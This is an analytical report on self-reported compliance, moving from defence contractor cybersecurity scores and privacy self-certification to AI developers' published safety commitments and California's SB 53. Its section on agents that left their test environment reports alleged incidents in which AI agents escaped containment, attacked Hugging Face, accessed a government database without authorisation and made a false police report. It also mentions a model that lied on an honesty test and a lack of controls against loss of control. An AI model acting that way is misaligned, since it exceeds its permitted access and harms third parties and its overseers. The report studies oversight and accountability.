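The US Department of Defense (DoD) relies on about 200,000 companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Many hold information that is sensitive but not classified, such as technical details of a weapon part. Since 2016, DoD has required these companies to protect it by meeting 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard. The deadline was the end of 2017, according to slides from DIBCAC (2020), DoD's team of assessors.

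Under the scoring method in DoD (2020), a contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it doesn't meet. *Reporting Your DoD Self Assessment (SPRS) Score*, by Compass IT Compliance, explains that the biggest deductions are for the most serious gaps. The deductions add up to more than 110, so a score can fall as low as −203.

Suppose a maker of aircraft parts admits to two small gaps, and an assessor then visits and finds three more:

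| Requirement | Points | Company's answer | Assessor's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a second proof of identity at login | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Scan systems for known weaknesses | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Assess security risks periodically | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Lock idle screens | 1 | Not met | Not met |
| Disable unused accounts | 1 | Not met | Not met |
| The other 105 requirements | | Met | Met |
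| **Score** | | **108** | **95** |

The corrected score of 95 still looks respectable, even though an intruder could log in with one stolen password. A company with fifteen one-point gaps would also get 95, so even an accurate score gives little information about which weaknesses a company has.

A contractor with a low score could still comply with its contract by having a plan to meet the outstanding requirements. A clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires it to report when it expects to reach a score of 110. Contractors' self-assessed scores and scores from government assessments both go into the Supplier Performance Risk System, a government database that the public can't search. The Pentagon could therefore compare a company's own score with the government's, but outsiders can't.

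### What the inspectors found

By 2018, contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents in just over three years, and the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general (DoD OIG) for an audit. NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019) reports that the auditors selected 26 contractors but could evaluate contracts from only nine. DoD OIG's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements.

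Four other audits between 2018 and 2023 reached similar conclusions. DoD OIG's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) covers all five audits, which examined 29 contractors, and five fraud investigations that the office supported.

| Weakness | Audits that found it (of 5) | Fraud investigations that found it (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
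| Known vulnerabilities not found or fixed in time | 4 | 5 |
| No strong passwords or second proof of identity | 4 | 2 |
| Activity logs not produced and reviewed | 3 | 4 |
| Poor physical security | 3 | 4 |
| Unused accounts left open | 1 | 3 |

These were basic failures, and the contractors included two that worked on military AI. The table counts audits, so it doesn't show how many of the 29 contractors had each weakness. The auditors didn't choose a random sample, and the fraud investigators started with companies they already suspected. A weakness also doesn't necessarily mean that a contractor made a false statement, because the contractor may have listed the gap in a plan.

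The clearest finding is that, in all five audits, government contracting officials had no process for verifying that contractors complied. The auditors made 116 recommendations, and 24 on oversight were still open in October 2023, some after four years. The Pentagon had meanwhile tightened its rules by requiring an assessment on record before it awarded a new contract. But DoD OIG's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* noted that this change did not apply to existing contracts.

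### Rising scores and falling confidence

The self-scores have improved since then. In a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, the average score was +51 in 2026, up from +33 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). But the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026.

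The 2025 average was the first positive one in the survey's history, so the 2024 average was zero or below, and nearly all contractors trusted their scores that year. This is some evidence of candour, because many companies were evidently willing to report that they fell far short at a time when a bad score and a plan could still be enough. It does not show that the scores were accurate, since a company can be honestly mistaken about its own network.

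Confidence may have fallen because companies had begun to check their own security more carefully. The survey took place in May 2026, when many contractors expected an outside assessment within months. MeriTalk reports that 97% of those already assessed had used an outside adviser or managed services firm to prepare, but only 63% passed at the first attempt. Companies assessed early were probably better prepared than most, so the rest might fail more often.

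### The move to outside assessment, and the pause

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, in response to the 2019 audit. It hardly changed what most contractors had to do. Its purpose was to find out whether they were doing it. After complaints about cost and complexity, the department simplified the scheme to three levels:

- Level 1 covers routine contract information. A company assesses itself against 15 requirements every year.
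- Level 2 covers more sensitive information and uses the 110 requirements. Some companies assess themselves every three years, but those with defence-related information would need an accredited outside assessor.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical information, and government assessors do the checking.

The first phase of the Pentagon's CMMC programme began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. Outside assessments were due to become a general condition of Level 2 contracts a year later. Poireault (2026) reports in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* that about 80,000 companies would have needed one. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms in December 2025. To assess 80,000 companies every three years, each firm would have had to complete about 290 assessments a year, more than one every working day. GAO warned that the Pentagon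 had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase. Officials said in the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that the costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Under a companion memo, contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside assessments from new solicitations and existing contracts, the law blog Byte Back (2026) reported. Self-assessments stayed compulsory, and the government kept the right to assess selected companies itself.

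Estimates of the cost differ widely. The Pentagon had estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate that obtaining certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800. If the larger figure includes the work of meeting the 110 requirements, much of it is for work that contractors had already been required to do for years. A company that leaves defense contracting because it can't afford to meet the standard may have been attesting to compliance it didn't have. But a small firm that does meet the standard still has to pay the assessor, so its complaint about the cost is fair.

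The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also argued that an assessment shows security only at one moment, and that CMMC ignored factory machinery. The first criticism applies at least as well to a self-assessment that a company repeats every three years. Davies acknowledged that the department still had to work out how to prove that contractors follow the rules, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. More than half of the over 1,100 responses to the department's consultation supported the pause. Katie Arrington, who previously held Davies's post, disagreed, writing in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was no time to loosen the standard.

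The reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The scheme is still in its first phase, and the Department of War's status page, *About CMMC*, lists only self-assessments for Levels 1 and 2. But most respondents to a survey by Redspin, which sells assessments, either had the Level 2 certificate or were still working towards it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

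### What a false score can cost

NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, a briefing for North Carolina contractors, points out that the law is the main deterrent while outside assessments are suspended. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, but not an honest mistake. If a contractor with a false score sent 20 invoices and a court put the loss at $500,000, the contractor could owe $1.5 million in trebled damages. Penalties at the 2023 maximum of $27,018 a claim would add $540,360, for a total of just over $2 million.

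The Act also lets an employee who knows that the score is false sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. This makes false scores more likely to be exposed than if the government had to find them all itself.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 its consultant told it that the true score was −142. According to the Justice Department, the company did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle in March 2025. That May, Raytheon and a company that bought part of its business paid $8.4 million over a system that allegedly lacked a required security plan. Georgia Tech's research arm paid $875,000 in September. The government alleged that it had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist, and that a laboratory doing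 defence work ran without antivirus software. These cases show that very inaccurate scores can stay in the database for years, but they do not show that such scores are common.

According to the compliance firm Ancitus, nine cybersecurity cases under the Act recovered $52 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and whistleblowers filed five of them. The average recovery was about $5.8 million. If a fifth of the 80,000 companies with sensitive defence information had false scores, and all nine cases came from this group, each of these companies would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being caught in a year. (The fifth is a guess, and not all nine were defence cases.) The expected penalty (pF in the earlier model of the decision to list) would then be about $3,200 a year, compared with the average of $155,204 a year that contractors in the CyberSheath survey budgeted for compliance.

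That comparison leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and the personal consequences for whoever signed. Companies also seem to worry more than the arithmetic would suggest. In a survey by the security vendor Kiteworks, 84% of contractors were concerned about liability for an inaccurate score, and 92% had brought in lawyers or compliance reviewers, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors*. Yet 80% of those with the weakest scores were confident that the scores would hold up in a review, and fear of a lawsuit won't lead a company to correct an error it doesn't know about.

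An AI developer faces this liability only if a false statement bears on federal money. A false answer about model security in a voluntary registry might lead to a consumer-protection or contract case, but would not by itself bring triple damages.

### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

Defence scores are secret, but the US also ran a public list. Under the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, American companies could receive Europeans' personal data if they promised to follow seven privacy principles. Each company certified itself every year to the Department of Commerce, which published the names.

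In 2008 the Australian consultancy Galexia reviewed the list's 1,597 entries and found 1,109 after removing duplicates and lapsed memberships. Of those, only 348 (31%) met the most basic requirements, such as giving people an affordable way to pursue a complaint. Another 206 companies claimed membership on their websites but were not current members.

Galexia read only public documents, so it learned nothing about how companies handled data. Some of the failures may have been clerical, and a company without a proper complaints procedure might still have protected its customers' data well. But most companies got something wrong even in these claims, which were the easiest to get right because anyone with a web browser could check them.

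The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business claims, brought 39 Safe Harbor cases, starting in 2009. Nearly all were against companies that claimed to be members but had let their membership lapse or had never joined. Only a few concerned how a member used data. In one of these, the commission alleged that Google had used Gmail users' information to launch a social network without giving them the notice and choice it had promised.

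Europe's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, mainly because of American surveillance. Its replacement, Privacy Shield, also relied on self-certification, and the court struck it down in 2020. The Federal Trade Commission's cases under Privacy Shield differed only a little from those under Safe Harbor. For instance, it alleged that the data-centre company RagingWire kept advertising its membership for months after it lapsed in January 2018, and had not done the required yearly check of its own statements while it was a member. Enforcement made it riskier for a company to lie about its membership than about its data practices, because a lapsed membership takes minutes to prove and a broken promise about data can take a long investigation.

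### The secure software form

In 2022, after Russian hackers had reached federal agencies through an update to SolarWinds software, the White House told agencies to use only software whose makers attested to secure development practices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a common form in March 2024 and opened an online repository for completed forms. The form, which a company's chief executive or a delegate had to sign, covered practices such as separating the systems that build software from the rest of the network and checking code for vulnerabilities. A company could submit an accredited assessor's report instead.

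In an executive order of January 2025, President Biden told CISA to start validating a sample of the forms against evidence. He also called for the results to be published with the companies' names, and encouraged officials to refer failures to the Attorney General. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025, before they could produce any results. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the common requirement, saying it was unproven and burdensome and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now sets its own requirements according to risk, and may still use the form.

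The word "unproven" was fair, but the government had cancelled the checks that might have provided proof. The public record does not show whether the signed forms were mostly true.

### Cyber Essentials, where someone reads the answers

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which the government launched in 2014, is the best counterexample. It asks for only five kinds of protection: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts, and defences against malware. At the basic level, a company answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an outside assessor marks the answers and can fail the company. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also scans the company's systems and tests a sample of its devices.

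Evaluations have been favourable. In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University examined 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet against the networks of small companies. The five controls fully or partly blocked nearly all of them. This is good evidence that the scheme requires the right controls, but the researchers assumed that companies had implemented them properly.

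A government-commissioned evaluation in 2024 came closer to measuring practice. Most certified organisations said the scheme had improved their understanding of cyber risks and the steps they took to reduce them. Officials also cite insurers' data in which organisations with the controls made 92% fewer claims. Some of that difference is probably a selection effect. The wealth manager St James's Place reported an 80% fall in security incidents after requiring the Plus certificate from its partner firms, but it had no comparison group.

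None of this directly measures whether the basic answers are true, and an assessor who sees only a questionnaire can miss a false answer that is stated confidently. But the scheme produces data that could be used to check. A company has to take the Plus test within three months of its basic certificate, so the tester examines systems that the company has just described. The share of companies that fail at the first attempt, and the controls they fail on, would give a nearly direct estimate of how often reviewed self-assessments are wrong. That estimate would probably be too low, since companies that expect a test have a reason to answer carefully.

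The scheme also keeps checks affordable by requiring much less than the American standard. An assessor can test five controls on a few laptops in a day or two, while checking 110 requirements across a factory takes far longer.

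## Have AI developers kept their published safety commitments?

Most leading AI developers have published the safety documents they promised. Their promises about conduct are harder to check, and several companies have reinterpreted or dropped a promise when it became inconvenient. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow their published rules, but each company writes its own. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked another company, which gave outsiders a rare chance to compare a developer's promises with its conduct.

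### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 companies. They used the commitments' wording to write 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled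 the rest. The team modelled its method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on their openness.

The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had kept that part of the promise, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13% (4 of 30).

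| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made images and sound so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and can't do | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Have people attack models to find flaws (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
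| Protect model weights | 17% |

The figure for model weights is 23% in the paper's detailed results. Those results give Palantir full marks, but the paper also lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. The figure is the lowest of the eight whichever Palantir score is correct.

A company may score zero because it hasn't disclosed what it does, rather than because it does nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. A company with an excellent programme for catching disloyal employees has good reason not to describe it, and would get the same zero as a company without one. The 17% is therefore a better measure of what companies disclose about protecting weights than of how well they protect them. The need for secrecy only partly excuses the low scores, though, because at least one company had published enough to pass each of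 the three indicators.

Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. Many companies passed the indicators on marking images and sound because they don't make models that produce either. The eight that do averaged 84%. All 16 companies passed the indicator on joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to the same government-run consortium.

Some companies had also assessed themselves, and the researchers sometimes disagreed. Salesforce counted its rewards for reporting software bugs, but didn't say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta counted publishing facts about its models as sharing information, but Wang and colleagues thought sharing information should mean telling governments or other companies something the public doesn't already know.

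The study can't show that signing changed anything, because the researchers did not score the companies as they were before July 2023, or score any company that never signed. Their automated searches looked for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a practice that started months before the first signature could be scored 1. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. They recommend that companies report within six months of signing such commitments, partly to show what they did differently as a result.

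### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks they produced

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made more specific promises. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to publish a safety framework, a document describing which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

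Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so days before the Seoul summit, so the promises made there can't explain those three frameworks. Most of the others, including those of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, appeared around the February 2025 deadline. That timing is fairly good evidence that the promise and its deadline led companies to publish. But eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework by late 2025, including the French developer Mistral and all three Chinese signatories.

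In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

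These scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately demanding and frontier AI is a young industry. But a company that copied the best provision among the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more without inventing anything new. Seven of the 12 did not mention an internal audit of AI risks, and none promised to let outside testers report their findings without interference.

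The grades apply to the text of the frameworks, so a company could raise its score by making more promises without keeping them, and a careful company that writes little would score badly. Rankings also depend on which documents the graders read. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind (21% to 20%), but AI Lab Watch, which also looked at other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

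### When keeping a promise becomes expensive

The most detailed list of broken and weakened promises comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes cases at four developers.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version came in August, six months late by the company's own timetable. In it, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a standard honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 72% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI's draft had contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. Grok 4, released in July between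 the two versions, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update materially improved a model's performance. In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 85% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31% for the model Google said it was based on. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said the old ones applied, and later said it had done additional ones. A week after the update, it released a new model with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that new model since the update. If so, Google may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, but users had the model for a week before they could read its evaluations.

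The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. Under its Preparedness Framework, that rating appeared to require safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of that ability. It therefore interpreted its own rule and judged the evidence itself, and no outside body could overrule it before the release.

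In February 2026 Anthropic openly dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if a model became dangerous before adequate safeguards were ready. It had promised much the same in Seoul. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

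Karnofsky's remark points to a problem with any promise that depends on the company's own measurements. If a test result would force a company to stop work while its rivals continue, the company has a strong reason to choose a lenient test or read the result generously. Under the earlier model of the decision to list, the company would lose so much by keeping such a promise that neither a modest gain in reputation nor a small fine would be enough to make it do so. Anthropic's decision at least gave readers a more accurate statement of what it would do.

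Each of the four companies has at least one documented case in which a promise proved weaker than a reader would have expected. These cases don't show what share of their promises the companies have kept, because a watchdog looks for failures, and a company that quietly delays a release to finish its tests may never make the news.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish a safety framework, according to Fortune (2026). They must also follow it, and may not make misleading statements about whether they do. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California State Assembly defines as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than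 $1 billion in damage. Companies must report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

The law gives legal force to self-attestations but lets each company decide what they contain. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune. Supporters consider this flexibility sensible. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies have much of the technical expertise, that rigid rules could soon become outdated, and that the disclosures will give legislators evidence for better laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

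Fining companies for breaking promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The law enforced the promises in this framework but not those in Anthropic's older, more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than the policy and says that it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Stelling and colleagues also judged the policy more comprehensive, and graded it instead of the framework.

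OpenAI also now has two documents. In May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under SB 53, while continuing to use its Preparedness Framework for its own safety decisions. The dispute may be unrelated, since the new document also serves as OpenAI's public summary under European rules.

The new framework soon led to another complaint. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for each category except harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for the major models it released between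 June and September. OpenAI had published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project these didn't assess loss of control. The group accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had written that it uses the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which allows exceptions, and it may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. Outsiders can see that the published reports lack the tiers, but can't tell whether OpenAI did the assessments.

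Even if a court upheld three violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million. Gallagher puts the company's value at $730 billion. In February, the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the first complaint. Neither complaint appears to have led to a fine under SB 53.

### The agents that left their test environment

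California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to the Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet from a test environment that July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says, according to the complaint, that it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

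Other developers had similar problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts within days. Four advocacy groups list more incidents in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). These incidents include unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police in a case involving an Anthropic model.

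The table sets OpenAI's public statements beside what the state and the Midas Project allege. No court has ruled on the allegations.

| What OpenAI told the public | What critics allege |
|---|---|
| It monitors for AI safety incidents, partly with automated tools | It ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents had got out |
| It tests models in environments secure enough to contain them | It knew that the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment |
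| It assesses loss of control in three tiers | It published no tier for the models it released from June to September |

On the first row, OpenAI could truthfully have answered yes to a registry question about whether it monitors its test environments. The state's complaint is about how well that monitoring worked. To reveal that, a questionnaire would have needed questions about how long OpenAI takes to notice an escape and how it knows.

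It is less clear that OpenAI broke its SB 53 framework. The company wrote that its risk assessments cover released models and, "in some cases", risks from internally used models getting around oversight. Agents escaping from a test environment might count, but the wording lets OpenAI decide which cases are covered. As in the earlier example of a clean SOC 2 report that left out the research cluster, the most dangerous activity was at the edge of what the document covered.

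SB 53 had a similar gap. According to Constantin, the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the law's disclosure or enforcement rules, so OpenAI revealed the event without being legally required to. OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed, but in August it asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI may be acting partly out of self-interest, since the rule would also bind its competitors, but the proposal would make mandatory what the company's own framework had left largely to its discretion.

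The graders had already identified loss of control as a weak point in late 2025, when Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on measures to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes. Nine of the 12 scored 10% or less, and companies typically described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they had. However, OpenAI had the highest score on these measures, at 30%. The grades therefore showed a weakness across the industry but would have poorly predicted which company would have the best-known failure. Companies with the most capable agents may also face more of these incidents, regardless of their written commitments.

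California has responded mainly with older laws. The attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and the state sued on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53, although the unfair competition law also allows claims based on breaches of other statutes. The state argues that OpenAI's assurances about safe testing misled its customers and the public. It wants penalties and a court order. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than SB 53's fines.

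Four days earlier, the advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX to halt further development, also under the unfair competition law, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The groups quote the companies' own warnings about catastrophe as evidence against them. Published statements can evidently create legal risk even when nobody has checked them. That risk might deter false assurances, but it might equally lead companies to publish fewer warnings.

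OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has a point about comparisons, because this count, like the number of cases in modern slavery statements, partly reflects how hard the company looked. Without common rules for what to count, nobody can tell whether 80 is high. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, even under subpoena. If that is true, readers of a voluntary registry would be unlikely to get them.

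One framework also seems to have delayed a product. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI paused work on an unreleased model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical" cyber capability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. It moved the model into isolated testing and promised an outside evaluation (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released*). OpenAI released Astra in early September with the "critical" rating, so the pause lasted about a month at most. Even a delay that short is a real disadvantage in a competitive market, and the framework gave OpenAI a threshold to act on. But the pause came only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI had strong reasons to be cautious with or without a framework.

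## What have AI registries and transparency indexes changed?

AI registries and transparency indexes have changed what some companies disclose, but there is much less evidence that they have changed companies' practices, and most of that evidence is the companies' own testimony. The most concrete result comes from New York City, where a law on hiring software has led to more than 100 published bias audits. But most of the employers that researchers checked there had published nothing. This may have been legal, because each employer decides whether the law applies to its software.

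### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023 the G7 governments drew up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. They later asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who follows it. The OECD opened a reporting scheme in February 2025. Organisations answer questions about how they identify risks, govern their AI work and authenticate content, among other subjects, and the OECD publishes the answers.

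Each organisation must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and must report again within 12 months, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that a listing is not an endorsement or certification. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports, and the first round eventually produced 25, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part.

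The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed reports from 20 organisations. When it announced the results, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" for evaluating risks. But the evidence was the organisations' own answers, with no earlier round for comparison. Companies may well have improved their testing, but they could have done so before the scheme opened.

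Participants also reported benefits within their organisations, which the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes as "internal capacity-building and coordination". For example, a company filling in the form might discover that its security and policy teams keep different lists of risks. Mutual-fund lawyers described a similar effect. This is the strongest argument for the Hiroshima framework, and it is plausible, but the evidence is very general and comes from organisations that had volunteered for the scheme and had reason to speak well of it.

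Readers outside those organisations seem to have benefited less from it. An analysis summarised by Observatorio Global UDLAP found that only about half of the people it covered who work on AI knew of the framework, and few knew it in depth. The analysis recommended tighter guidance to make the reports comparable, and clearer information about auditing to help readers distinguish what a company has implemented from what it intends to do.

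In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version, aimed partly at smaller firms, with different questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). They include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Meta, xAI, and two companies that reported in the first round, Anthropic and Google, are not on the list of pledges, though they could still submit reports without pledging. The number of participants may therefore double while the scheme covers fewer of the companies that build the most capable models.

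### STAR for AI

The uptake of STAR for AI is hard to determine. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR for AI* cites over 3,400 assessments, but that figure is for the older cloud programme on which STAR for AI builds, and the Alliance's programme pages give no separate total for AI services. Microsoft has reached Level 2, but OpenAI's listing covered only general cloud security and gave no information about how OpenAI protects or tests its models.

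No one appears to have studied how specific the answers are, or whether companies changed anything in order to give them. Such a study would be feasible, because the Cloud Security Alliance publishes the submitted documents with each listing. Researchers could count how many answers name a date, a responsible person or a measurable limit rather than restating the question. They could also look for answers that changed from no to yes between one year and the next, and ask the company for evidence of what had changed. Galexia did something comparable for Safe Harbor using only public documents. Comparing members with non-members would be harder, because the Alliance promotes Level 2 partly to companies that already have an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, and their security was probably better than average to begin with.

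### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index differs from a registry in that academics choose the companies and grade them. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators on which it has disclosed enough about its flagship model. The indicators cover how the company built the model, the model itself, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gives the results of all three editions.

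| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score | Source of the information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' searches for the other 6 | New set of 100 |

The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) found that companies disclosed much more about what their models could do than about what could go wrong. Average scores were 62% for capabilities, 24% for risks and 17% for computing power.

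The rise in 2024 was mostly a real increase in disclosure. The criteria stayed the same, but companies could now include previously unpublished information in a report for the index, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. If each of those earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, not far above the previous year's 37. The remaining difference could easily come from the change in participating companies.

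Companies could disclose more without changing how they built or tested models. Several, for instance, clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data. This information was useful and could earn them points, but they had presumably not used such labour the year before either.

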